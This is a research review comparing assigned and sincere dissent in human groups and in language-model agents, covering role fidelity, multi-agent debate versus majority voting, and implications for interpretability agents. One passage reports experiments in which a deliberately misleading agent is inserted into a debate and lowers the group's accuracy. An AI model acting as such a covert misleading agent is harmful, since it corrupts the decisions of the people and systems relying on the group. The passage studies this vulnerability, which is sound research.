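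The puzzles are also easier than labeling features in other ways. Each has one right answer that fits in a short sentence, and the feedback is always a clear yes or no, whereas a feature can respond weakly, respond to several unrelated things, or follow a pattern that no short sentence captures. The first guess is also wrong in a predictable direction in most of these puzzles, while machine-written feature labels can be too broad or too narrow. An agent can't know in advance whether a sentence that fits its label or one that doesn't will expose the mistake, so the instruction should ask for a sentence on which two candidate labels disagree.

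Circuits are less like number rules, because two different circuits can produce the same output for every input, and then only an intervention inside the network can tell them apart. Two different number rules always give different answers for some triple of numbers, so enough tests will separate them.

The second puzzle that Jhaveri and colleagues used is a little closer to this. A machine lights up depending on which objects sit on it, and the model has to work out which objects matter and whether turning it on takes all of them, any one of them, or some other combination. The "any one of them" rule resembles the backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit. Think-in-Opposites helped all five reasoning models on this puzzle but had no overall effect on models without reasoning. Among the reasoning models, Qwen3-32B went from 57% to 86%, while two others gained only two points each.

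An agent could apply POPPER's statistics to features by using the rival explanation as the null hypothesis instead of "no connection". To choose between "plural nouns" and "plural nouns in algebra", the agent could test the statement that the feature activates equally on plural nouns inside and outside algebra. Repeated small p-values would count against the broad label specifically, with a known limit on how often the agent rejects it by mistake.

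## Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters in human groups

An agent told to test its own hypothesis still has only one point of view. A group can have a second, which a member either sincerely holds or has been assigned to argue. In experiments that compare the two, sincere dissent usually changes how people think more than assigned dissent does. A group with an assigned advocate can still do better than a group with no dissent, though the evidence for this is mixed.

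### Sincere and assigned minorities

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere minority with three versions of a devil's advocate. People knew that the first advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the second disagreed with it, and didn't know what the third believed. The sincere minority did better than all three advocates on the number and quality of solutions people produced.

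An earlier study suggested a reason, which the researchers call bolstering. Its devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. They didn't know what the advocate believed, so they might have been reacting to that uncertainty rather than to the role. The 2001 experiment makes that less likely, because telling people what the advocate believed didn't eliminate the gap.

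Nemeth later told Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that the effect comes from the dissenter's belief and not from the information the dissenter gives. In her view, people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. But this doesn't explain why the advocate who was known to agree with the assigned position also did worse. The assignment itself may be the problem, since listeners know the advocate would have objected even without believing the position.

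The experiment measured ideas, which an alternative-hypothesis generator is supposed to supply. Its results don't show whether people chose the right answer more often.

### Biased searches and losing investments

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, measured confirmation bias directly by checking whether groups sought information that supported the option they favoured. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

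Genuine disagreement within a group did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information. Confidence was an important part of the explanation. A group that is less sure of its choice has more reason to read the evidence against it, and a colleague who sincerely disagrees probably lowers people's confidence more than one who was assigned to disagree.

The two kinds of dissent can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. Participants first decided individually how to divide money between two alternatives. The researchers used these answers to form groups of three that either agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups of each kind a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell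 in the groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

One possible reason is that the role makes it easier for a real minority to speak up. But escalating less isn't always the better decision, since a losing investment can still have the best future prospects. The researchers also discuss how rational the groups' behaviour was.

### Choosing a pilot

A "hidden profile" is a task in which each member's own information points to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining what its members know. This makes it a good test of dissent, because the group has all the information it needs to find the correct answer.

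Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked students to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. Each candidate had ten good or bad points, but no student saw all of them:

| Information | Best candidate | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| What one member saw | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
| What the group knew in total | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

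The students memorised their information and wrote down which candidate they preferred. The researchers waited until then to assemble groups of three, so they could create disagreement whether or not anyone in the group was right. They analysed 135 groups.

| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best pilot | Share of facts about the best pilot that came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% | 46% |
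| They disagreed, and nobody was right | 46 | 26% | 58% |
| They disagreed, and one member was right | 42 | 62% | 77% |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% | Not analysed |

Groups with any disagreement talked for 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of all the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for the unanimous groups. Members of one unanimous group stated their preferences and finished without exchanging any information. Whether a group held two opinions or three made no difference to the decisions.

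I think the middle result is weaker than it looks. It gets the most attention because it suggests that dissent helps even when the dissenter is wrong. But picking one of four candidates at random would be right 25% of the time, so disagreement without a correct member only brought groups up to the level of chance. These groups weren't simply guessing, though, since the ones that discussed the best candidate more were more likely to choose her. The difference between 7% and 26% would also not have been statistically significant if one more of the 28 unanimous groups had chosen the best candidate.

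The effect of a correct dissenter is much larger, and no single member could prove which candidate was best. But the researchers couldn't assign people to prefer the best candidate. In a pretest, only 11% of students preferred that candidate when given partial information, and such students may also weigh evidence better or argue more persuasively.

An older experiment found no benefit from disagreement. In 1985 Stasser and Titus, who devised the hidden-profile task, gave group members information designed to split them between two wrong answers. These groups solved the task 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose information pointed to one wrong answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reply that the information produced the intended preferences in at most 15 of the 57 groups.

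### An advocate for every option

A group can't count on having a sincere dissenter who is right. It can instead assign someone to argue for each option, so that the right one always has a defender. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, tried this with 84 students in 28 groups of three. Each group made four decisions, such as which of three apartments to rent.

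Half of the groups discussed freely. In the other half, each member argued for a different option for three minutes, regardless of their own view, and then they swapped until everyone had argued for all three. The first three decisions were hidden profiles.

Groups with devil's advocates mentioned 60% of the facts, compared with 53% for groups in free discussion. They also mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew, 44% compared with 38%, and improved with practice, from 37% of these facts in the first task to 49% in the fourth.

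The decisions did not clearly improve. Across both kinds of group, 7% of the hidden-profile decisions were right, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. No group found the right option unless a member had favoured it from the start. Groups chose the option that most or all members had preferred before they talked in 74 of the 81 decisions where those first preferences allowed a prediction.

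This 7% can't be fairly compared with the 62% for groups with a sincere and correct dissenter, because these tasks were harder. In 64 of 84 cases, all three members began with the same wrong preference. The experiment was also small, with only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement in decisions. Still, having someone defend the right option for nine minutes in every advocate group wasn't enough.

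In the fourth task, each member's information already pointed to the right answer. The groups chose correctly 89% of the time, with no significant difference between the two procedures, so there was no clear sign that the advocates talked their groups out of correct conclusions.

A separate experiment helps explain why the extra facts had so little effect. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) tested participants individually. Each participant received partial information, formed a preference, then read the transcript of an imaginary discussion in which every fact came up. Most kept their first, wrong choice and rated the facts that supported it as more credible and more important than the facts against it. Most people who read the same kind of transcript without first forming a preference chose correctly.

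### When a devil's advocate helped

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with an assigned devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion. The groups worked on a murder mystery in which each member held a clue that the others lacked. The researchers told the devil's advocate to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage them to think differently (Roberto, 2012, *Devil's Advocates*).

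They also had more affective conflict, meaning personal friction. Waddell and colleagues warn that this could make a decision harder to carry out, and recommend the technique only for teams used to constructive criticism. They also expect a smaller benefit where people's own information is more misleading, as it was in the apartment task. Nobody observed the advocates at work, so we don't know which of their instructions helped.

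Kasi's 2018 thesis, *Implications of an Assigned Devil's Advocate Role in a Negotiations Context*, found a similar pattern among 148 people, who worked in groups of four on "Lost at Sea", an exercise in ranking salvaged items by their value for survival. Groups with a devil's advocate gave more accurate answers and reported less cohesion, but no significant loss of trust. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't.

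These results contradict the others less than they seem to, because the researchers compared the advocate with different things.

| Experiment | The devil's advocate competed with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemeth and colleagues | A sincere minority | Number and quality of solutions | Advocate did worse |
| Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey | A real split in the group | One-sided search for information | Advocate did worse |
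| Greitemeyer and colleagues, rotating advocates | Free discussion | Facts mentioned | Advocates did better |
| The same experiment | Free discussion | Correct decisions | No clear difference |
| Waddell and colleagues | Free discussion | Correct decisions | Advocate did better |
| Kasi | No advocate | Accuracy of a ranking | Advocate did better |

An assigned advocate can be worse than a sincere dissenter and still be better than no dissenter. The results from the apartment task and the murder mystery do conflict, since both studies split information among the group members and compared advocates with free discussion.

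That difference probably comes partly from how strongly people's own information misled them and partly from the instructions. The advocates in the apartment task argued for a side, while the one in the murder mystery asked questions. A question such as "How do we know he was at home?" can prompt whoever holds a clue to share it. Roberto also reports from his other research that advocates do better when they get people to explore new options than when they only criticize existing ones.

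It also matters whether the advocate knows something the others don't. Greitemeyer and colleagues point out that in earlier research on devil's advocates, every group member had the same information. An advocate in such a group can only help people make better use of that information, which a single person can also do by considering the problem from another side. In the murder mystery, every member, including the advocate, had a clue to contribute. A critic sub-agent that reads only the same experiment log as the other agents resembles the advocates in the earlier research.

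### A devil's advocate in military intelligence

Laboratory groups disband after an hour or two, and their mistakes have few consequences. The best-known permanent devil's advocate, by contrast, is an Israeli military unit called Ipcha Mistabra, or the Devil's Advocate Unit. The military created it after the Agranat Commission, an official inquiry that followed Egypt and Syria's surprise attack on Israel in 1973, recommended a unit to challenge the prevailing intelligence assessment. By 2023 it had shrunk to a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief.

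In September 2023, shortly before Hamas's October 7 attack, the prevailing assessment was that the group wanted quiet in Gaza. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the unit's head disputed this four times. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He sent written notes to senior military and political decision-makers on September 21 and 26, gave a talk at an annual intelligence meeting on the 26th, and repeated the argument before the head of military intelligence on the 27th.

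The account comes from an Israeli television report quoting a letter the officer wrote on December 3, after the attack. The Cipher Brief also mentions two written assessments in September. In the published quotations, the officer predicts a confrontation but doesn't describe an invasion or give a date. Caution is sensible because, as the Combating Terrorism Center notes, several early "facts" about October 7 later proved doubtful or false.

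If the account is accurate, this one case is enough to show that an assigned dissenter can be broadly right, reach the people in charge and still not change their minds. We can't estimate from it how often such a unit is right, because we would also need to count the times the unit challenged an assessment that turned out to be correct.

That count affects how seriously anyone should take a warning. As an invented example, suppose the chance of an attack in a given month is 1%, and the unit disputes the reassuring view in 80% of the months before an attack but also in 20% of the months when none is coming. A warning then raises the chance of an attack from 1% to only about 4%. A unit with a duty to disagree will tend to raise many false alarms, and its readers may learn to discount its warnings.

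The case also cannot show that a sincere dissenter would have succeeded. The officer may well have believed his own argument, and his readers may have doubted it because of his job. But The Times of Israel also reports that the army misread or ignored information from surveillance soldiers at the border, who had not been assigned to disagree. The military's inquiry, which it published in February 2025 according to the Hoover Institution (2025), found the same problem on the night before the attack. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes how officers attributed signs of Hamas activity to the group's general concerns.

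### Which effects need a believable dissenter

The experiments suggest several ways in which dissent can work, and not all of them depend on whether the dissenter means it.

Dissent doesn't have to be sincere to bring known facts into the discussion. The students who took turns as advocates knew that everyone was playing a part, but they still brought up more facts. A clue in a murder mystery is equally useful whether someone asks for it out of curiosity or because they were told to.

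Groups seem to search more widely for new evidence and options when they believe a dissenter is sincere. In *Minority Influence Theory*, Nemeth values minority views less for winning people over than for stimulating what she calls divergent thinking, in which people consider options that neither side has proposed. Sincere dissent had a stronger effect in both her 2001 experiment and the one with employees and managers. A devil's advocate may also put in less effort. Business Standard's *Book Extract* argues that people assigned to disagree have little to gain by pressing their case, and suggests giving roles to experts with different knowledge instead.

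Getting people to re-examine evidence they already have is the hardest effect to produce. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, trained some groups to recognise common biases and gave them a practice exercise. The training led groups to discuss more information but didn't improve their decisions. Decision quality was related to how individual members evaluated the information, not to what the group discussed. Sincere disagreement made people more partisan in what they said but less biased in how they evaluated what they heard, and it improved decisions in untrained groups. None of these experiments shows that an assigned advocate makes people's evaluations less biased.

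Bolstering works against the benefits of dissent. Listeners who treat an objection as part of a game can answer it by rehearsing their own case, and end up more convinced than before. An objection is harder to dismiss this way when listeners believe the dissenter is sincere, although Klocke's result suggests that sincere dissent can also make people argue more for their own side.

When nobody in a group disagrees, Nemeth prefers having people seriously work out why they might be wrong to appointing a devil's advocate in the usual sense. She described to Schlitz an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, that requires a written memo against each stock it has decided to buy. The memo takes several days and has to stand up to questioning. She said this was "like a clone of authentic dissent" because people who do it stimulate their own thinking. The example illustrates the idea but doesn't test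 it, since it covers a single firm with no comparison group.

The readers who did well on Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's transcripts had no earlier choice to defend, which suggests that such a reader can also substitute for a dissenter. This supports giving a team of sub-agents a separate judge, as long as the judge reads all the evidence before it sees anyone's hypothesis.

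## Language models assigned to argue a side

In human groups, an assigned dissenter usually changes people's thinking less than a sincere one does. A language model assigned to dissent may not even argue its side, because some models drop the role when the evidence goes against it. Dropping the role could ruin a procedure that needs two sides, or it could give the judge useful information about the claim.

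### Three advocates and a fact-check

*When Roles Fail* tests the roles in TRUST, a system that rates political statements. Three models each read a statement and a fact-check report, then score the statement's factual quality from −2 to 2. The critical advocate looks for reasons to reject the statement, the balanced advocate checks only whether it can be verified, and the charitable advocate looks for whatever is valid or well meant in it. One statement is that electric vehicles are already carbon-neutral over their full lifecycle. A charitable advocate could concede that this is exaggerated and still argue that electric vehicles pollute less than petrol cars.

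Role fidelity is the share of texts that take the assigned side. To measure it, *When Roles Fail* had another model, Mistral Large, read each advocate's reasoning and classify it as critical, balanced or charitable. These roles count as −1, 0 and 1, and the average drift over $N$ texts is

$$\text{drift}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_i^{\text{classified}}-r_i^{\text{assigned}}\right)$$

A charitable advocate that always wrote neutral texts would have a drift of −1, and one that always attacked the statement would have −2.

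In ordinary runs on 30 English statements, with five texts per statement, the critical advocate (Gemini 2.5 Flash) kept its role in 80% of texts and the balanced one (GPT-5.2) in 89%. The charitable advocate (Claude Sonnet 4.6) kept its role in only 10%, with a drift of −1.36. But the prompt also included an instruction that the fact-check always takes precedence, so Claude may have been following that instruction instead of the one to argue charitably. A revised prompt called for the valid core of a statement even when the fact-check contradicts it. Claude then kept its role in 39% of texts, while Mistral Large kept the same role in 67%.

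| Charitable advocate | Argued for the statement | Neutral | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, original prompt | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| Claude, revised prompt | 39% | 23% | 38% |
| Mistral, revised prompt | 67% | 23% | 10% |

When Mistral failed to argue its assigned side, it usually took a neutral position, while Claude more often argued the other side. Mistral also did better on 30 German statements (68% against 48%), but it was classifying its own texts in this comparison, which may have inflated its score.

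### When the facts oppose the role

The paper describes two ways roles fail. In the "epistemic floor effect", a fact-check that contradicts the statement stops the charitable advocate from defending it. In "role-prior conflict", what a model learned in training stops the critical advocate from attacking a statement that is broadly correct. For example, Gemini was assigned to criticize the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run. Mainstream economics supports this claim, and Gemini endorsed it in two of five runs.

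The table shows how often each role survived at each factual score, with the number of texts in brackets. Both advocates had separate tests for this comparison.

| Factual score | Charitable role kept (Claude) | Critical role kept (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | no texts | 100% (22) |
| −1, selectively distorted | 0% (75) | 78% (72) |
| 0, opinion or unverifiable | 51% (35) | 0% (2) |
| 1, largely plausible | 100% (40) | 0% (32) |
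| 2, factually verified | no texts | 0% (22) |

Neither role survived when the evidence opposed it. *When Roles Fail* takes the 78% as a sign that the critical role is more stable, since the charitable role never survived at the same score. But a score of −1 means that the facts count against the statement, which makes a critic's work easier. When the facts supported the statement, the hardest condition for a critic, Gemini abandoned the critical role and argued for the statement in all 54 texts.

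The pattern is also partly a result of the measurement method, because the advocates assigned the factual scores themselves. The charitable prompt includes an instruction to score generously, so an advocate that follows it well will give fewer negative scores. On the same English statements, Gemini gave a negative score in 63% of its texts as critic, Claude in 50% as charitable advocate and Mistral in 22%. A text that describes a statement as distorted is also likely to read as critical. The table therefore shows that an advocate's score agrees with its reasoning, but not that facts caused the collapse.

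Changing the fact-checker is a better test, because the advocate doesn't control the report. On the German statements, Perplexity's reports listed an average of 2.5 contradictions per statement, compared with 1.3 in Gemini's. Claude's fidelity was 33% with Perplexity's reports and 48% with Gemini's. This supports the idea that contradictions weaken the charitable role, but Mistral's fidelity hardly changed, and on English statements Claude's was slightly higher with Perplexity. The significance test for the German result (p = 0.007) treated 150 texts as independent, although they came from only 30 statements.

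### Disagreement on request

Models disagree more readily when a question has no factual answer to check against. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) had pairs of recent models discuss survey questions, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. In 300 cases, one model was privately instructed to oppose the message it was answering, and all 300 replies disagreed. Without the instruction, 52% of the replies at the same points had expressed strong agreement.

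Qian also tried a vaguer instruction, which had less effect. It told models to stress-test each position and not to agree without a substantive reason. When both models were copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, they mostly moved from strong to qualified agreement, and only 12% of their replies leaned towards disagreement, compared with 44% in pairs from different developers. Someone who wants a critic to object, and not merely add qualifications, may need a different model as well as a firmer prompt.

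Models switched answers only slightly more often after receiving forced objections (7.7% of cases) than in the ordinary discussions (6.4%). The questions have no correct answers, so we can't tell whether more models should have switched. Qian suggests that the models had little new information to exchange because they all worked from the same prompt and similar knowledge, and recommends giving agents different information or tools.

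Some models ignore an adversarial role. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), six agents, one with an adversarial persona, voted on the provisions of a constitution. A Mistral model in the adversarial role never voted against a proposal in four sessions, while a model from Z-AI voted against 94% of the time. Mistral was the better charitable advocate in *When Roles Fail*, so its success there may partly reflect a general readiness to agree. A trial that reports no benefit from a devil's advocate should therefore report how often the advocate dissented.

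### An Advocate and a Skeptic

Even an agent that stays in its role can produce poor objections. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, GPT-4o mini played both the Advocate and the Skeptic, and GPT-5 mini graded how well each argument followed the agent's instructions, justified its claims and cited the essay.

The Advocate met the standard for following instructions 93.6% of the time, and the Skeptic 84.2%. The Skeptic kept disagreeing, but its most common violation was to comment on the essays' placeholders for names and numbers, despite instructions to ignore them. An agent that must find a weakness in every essay may sometimes pick whatever is easiest to criticize. The Advocate's main fault was overstatement, and its worst texts praised features that the essay didn't have.

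The paper also tested whether a model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to its own words, predicted these grades. On two sets of essays, the best rank correlations between confidence and overall quality were 0.38 and 0.32 for the Advocate, and 0.21 and 0.20 for the Skeptic. The grading may explain part of the difference, since most of the Skeptic's errors were plain rule violations and its grades varied less. All four figures are optimistic because each is the best of many confidence measures. These results give a judge little reason to use a skeptic's confidence to sort its good objections from its bad ones.

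The experiment didn't test whether the two roles made the final essay scores more accurate.

### Beliefs written into a prompt

Researchers have also tried to give models something closer to sincere disagreement. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) added a "belief box" to each agent's prompt. The box lists statements the agent is supposed to believe, each with a strength from 1 to 5. A separate instruction sets how open-minded the agent should be. The researchers tested Llama 3.3, Phi-4 and GPT-4o mini, mainly on 46 ethical cases from different professions.

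Agents told to be more open-minded changed their beliefs more often, both when the new argument supported the answer that the dataset treats as right and when it supported the other answer. An agent given the same instruction before it reads a critic's objections may therefore drop correct explanations along with wrong ones.

An agent also persuaded others better when its box contained the claim it was arguing for, especially when the belief was set to full strength. When the box contained the opposite claim, a stronger belief made Llama and GPT-4o mini less persuasive, but not Phi-4. This resembles the advantage sincere dissenters have in human groups, but the beliefs in the box are also assigned. An agent told to believe one thing and argue another has conflicting instructions, and that conflict alone could weaken its arguments.

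In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by first measuring how models answered without an assigned role. They asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions several times, with different wordings, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. In debates on these questions, all four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own answer. But when GPT-5 compared the same model's arguments for both sides, it rated those against the model's own answer as clearer and more relevant.

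The judge's own opinions may explain the first result. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side about 85% of the time when different models debated the same question. If the judge and the debaters often shared an opinion, a model that argued for its own answer was often arguing for the judge's too. Carro and colleagues used questions without correct answers, so their experiment can't show whether a judge would be right more often if it favored the side that a model would choose for itself.

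### Arguing against a right answer

A devil's advocate has to argue for something false when the leading explanation is right. Experiments with deliberately misleading agents give some idea of the risk. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, put one such agent among three debaters, and the group's accuracy usually fell, by between 10% and almost 40%. GPT-4o was the most resistant of the models they tested, all of which are now old.

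A misleading agent does less harm when it is outnumbered. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one model made a decision after reading the opinions of five peers. For most models, accuracy held up when one or two peers argued for a wrong answer but collapsed when three did. One devil's advocate among five agents is therefore probably safer than one that supplies half the arguments in a debate. The deciding model wasn't told that some peers had been instructed to mislead it. A judge told which agent was required to object could discount that agent's confidence and check its specific points, though Ko and colleagues didn't test this.

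Whether opposition is worth the risk depends on how often the first answer is wrong. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Duckworth and colleagues (2023) varied how strongly they prompted agents to agree with one another. They found that strong disagreement probably helps on puzzles with counter-intuitive answers, but for medical exam questions they chose a prompt specifying 90% agreement. Explanations of neural networks could resemble either case. HyVE's first guesses on small networks were often right, while Gemini's explanations of Llama-3-8B were mostly wrong.

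A milder approach is to tell agents to voice any disagreement they already have. Unlike a devil's advocate, an agent given this instruction objects only when its own answer differs. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* that telling agents not to withhold dissent increased the benefit of discussion.

### A broken procedure or a useful signal

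TRUST combines the scores of three advocates because its result is meant to reflect three perspectives. If role collapse leads the charitable advocate to attack the statement, the system counts the critical perspective twice and presents the result as if it included a defence. This does the most harm when the fact-check is wrong, because a defender that accepts the report won't look for the mistake. In interpretability, a strong but misleading logit-lens result could have the same effect, because a devil's advocate that shares Gemini's habit of treating such results as proof would concede when an objection was needed.

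The opposite view is that when an advocate gives up, this is evidence against the claim it was assigned to defend. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often the advocate gives up on wrong claims than on right ones.

Suppose half of all explanations are wrong, and a defender gives up on 60% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones. An explanation it gives up on then has an 80% chance of being wrong. A perfectly obedient defender never gives up, so it can't provide this signal.

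*When Roles Fail* doesn't show how often advocates abandon correct claims and how often they abandon incorrect ones, because it compares these collapses with the advocates' own scores instead of an independent answer. A collapse may reflect only the model's own assessment of the claim, which a judge could get more easily by asking for it. Collapses are a useful signal if trying to defend a claim exposes problems that a direct question would miss.

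The small circuits that Khan and colleagues built have known answers, so they could be used to settle whether a defender giving up is a useful sign that an explanation is wrong. A defender would receive a right explanation for some components and a plausible wrong one for others, along with the experimental results. Researchers would record how often it gave up on each kind, then ask the same model, with the same budget, how likely each explanation was to be right. Giving up would be a useful signal if it predicted errors better than the model's estimates did, or improved predictions when combined with them.

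The experiment would also need some correct explanations paired with misleading measurements, such as an ablation that shows no effect because a backup head takes over. A defender that abandons these as readily as the wrong explanations is only repeating the measurements. One judge could then read the defences in which the model gave up its side, while a second read defences of the same explanations from a model that kept arguing. If the second judge made fewer errors, the first lacked arguments it needed because the defender had given up. If the first judge did better, forcing the defender to keep arguing would have hidden useful evidence.

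## Debate among language models compared with voting

Agents can also disagree without being assigned sides. In multi-agent debate, several instances of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, in the hope of correcting wrong answers. The obvious alternative is a majority vote, in which each agent answers once without seeing the others' answers. Voting takes far less computation, so debate is worth running only if it is more accurate, and the standard form of debate usually isn't.

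### How a standard debate runs

Du and colleagues set the pattern in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), and many later systems follow it:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' answers along with its own, and gives an updated answer using theirs as advice.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
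4. The most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

Suppose five agents have to decide whether an SAE feature responds to plural nouns in general or only to plural nouns in algebra. Three choose algebra and two choose the general label. A vote would end there and select algebra, whereas in a debate each agent reads all five answers and can change its own.

Step 4 is a vote, so if a debate beats a single agent, the improvement may come from the discussion or simply from counting five answers instead of one. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated these two effects in *Debate or Vote* by counting the votes both before and after the discussion.

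### Why the average belief doesn't move

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect little benefit from the discussion. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. Each answer it reads raises that answer's count by one.

Say an agent has $a$ right counts and $b$ wrong ones, so its belief in the right answer is $p = a/(a+b)$. It reads $n$ answers from agents who are each right with the same probability $p$. On average $np$ of those answers are right, so its expected new belief is

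$$\frac{a+np}{a+b+n}=\frac{p(a+b)+np}{a+b+n}=p$$

If an agent starts with 3 right counts and 2 wrong ones, and receives five answers that are each right 60% of the time, it can expect to add 3 right counts and 2 wrong ones. That makes 6 right out of 10, which is still 60%. A single debate can raise or lower this share, but on average it stays the same. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

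A majority vote does better with the same five answers. If the agents are independent and each is right 60% of the time, there is a 68% chance that at least three are right.

The standard debate also ends in a vote, so the fair comparison is between voting at once and voting after the discussion. The same model gives the figures for five agents who start with five counts each and choose between two answers:

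| One agent is right | Vote at once | One round of debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 8% |
| 40% | 32% | 33% |
| 60% | 68% | 67% |
| 80% | 94% | 92% |

The discussion makes the final vote slightly less accurate because the same chance results shift all five agents' beliefs in the same direction. If only one of the first five answers happens to be right, every agent's belief in the correct answer falls from 60% to 40%, and the majority is then even less likely to be right than a single agent.

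The table also shows that if each agent is more likely to be wrong than right on a two-way question, voting makes the group less accurate than any one member. With more than two possible answers, the right one doesn't need a majority. Choi and colleagues prove that if it is the most likely answer, the vote's chance of success approaches 100% as the number of agents grows. Their bound requires a large group, though, with more than 50 agents if there are two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%.

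The martingale result requires that the agents whose answers an agent reads share, on average, that agent's belief. This condition holds when identical agents all read one another. It can fail when three agents are connected in a line, so that only the middle one reads both of the others.

### Seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of each of two small open models on arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of everyday reasoning, and judging which of two replies is more helpful or harmless. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

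| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Debate, two rounds of revision | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, five rounds of revision | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

The study also tested a debate in which agents read only some of the others' answers and one in which a central agent merges the answers. None of the nine debate settings matched the vote's average for either model. The debates also used far more tokens. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, if the model writes half of the tokens used for one answer, two rounds of revision among five agents use as many tokens as 35 single answers, compared with five for the vote.

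The vote's higher average for Qwen comes from a single arithmetic benchmark of 100 questions, on which the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. Without that benchmark, both methods average a little over 73%, and the debate scores higher on medicine, logic, one of the everyday-reasoning tests and the comparison of replies. For Llama, the vote leads on five of the seven benchmarks. The safest conclusion is that debate gave no consistent benefit and lowered accuracy substantially on arithmetic.

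How the researchers read off the final answer turned out to matter a great deal. Choi and colleagues told agents to end with the answer in a fixed format. When they instead extracted answers as Du and colleagues had, the ranking on school mathematics reversed:

| Method | Fixed format | Earlier extraction |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 87% | 66% |
| Two-round debate | 89% | 75% |
| Majority vote | 94% | 67% |

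Some of the gains that earlier studies credited to debate may therefore be answers that a program had failed to read.

Choi and colleagues tested the martingale model directly by tracking the agents' average accuracy over five rounds. Accuracy stayed nearly flat in most cases, as the model predicts, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40%. Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic was flat but started at 54%, although a single Qwen agent scored 81% on the same benchmark. If the first measurement was taken after the agents had exchanged answers once, the flat line leaves out a large early loss.

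The pattern roughly held for larger models. With three GPT-4 agents, the vote and the debate scored within about a point of each other on four benchmarks, except that the longest debate about helpful replies scored 1.5 points below the vote. Giving Qwen agents personas such as doctor and psychologist gave debate a small gain on medicine (84% against 82%), but debate still fell short on school mathematics with personas such as lawyer and economist.

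### Five copies are fewer than five voters

The vote's success in the model depends on the agents making independent mistakes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, give a formula for what happens when they don't. If the correlation between two agents' answers is $\rho$, then $N$ agents are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7.

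In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions, and all five gave the same answer on almost four-fifths of them. A single agent was right 75.1% of the time, and the agents' vote was right 76.2% of the time. If their errors had been independent, voting would have raised accuracy to about 90%, even on questions with only two options. The questions differ in difficulty, and when one copy gets a question wrong, the others tend to get it wrong too.

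Explanations of neural networks can have the same problem. If every run of Gemini mistakes a strong signal for evidence of a causal role, as Gemini often did with Llama-3-8B, neither a vote nor a discussion among the runs is likely to correct the mistake.

### Giving right answers more weight

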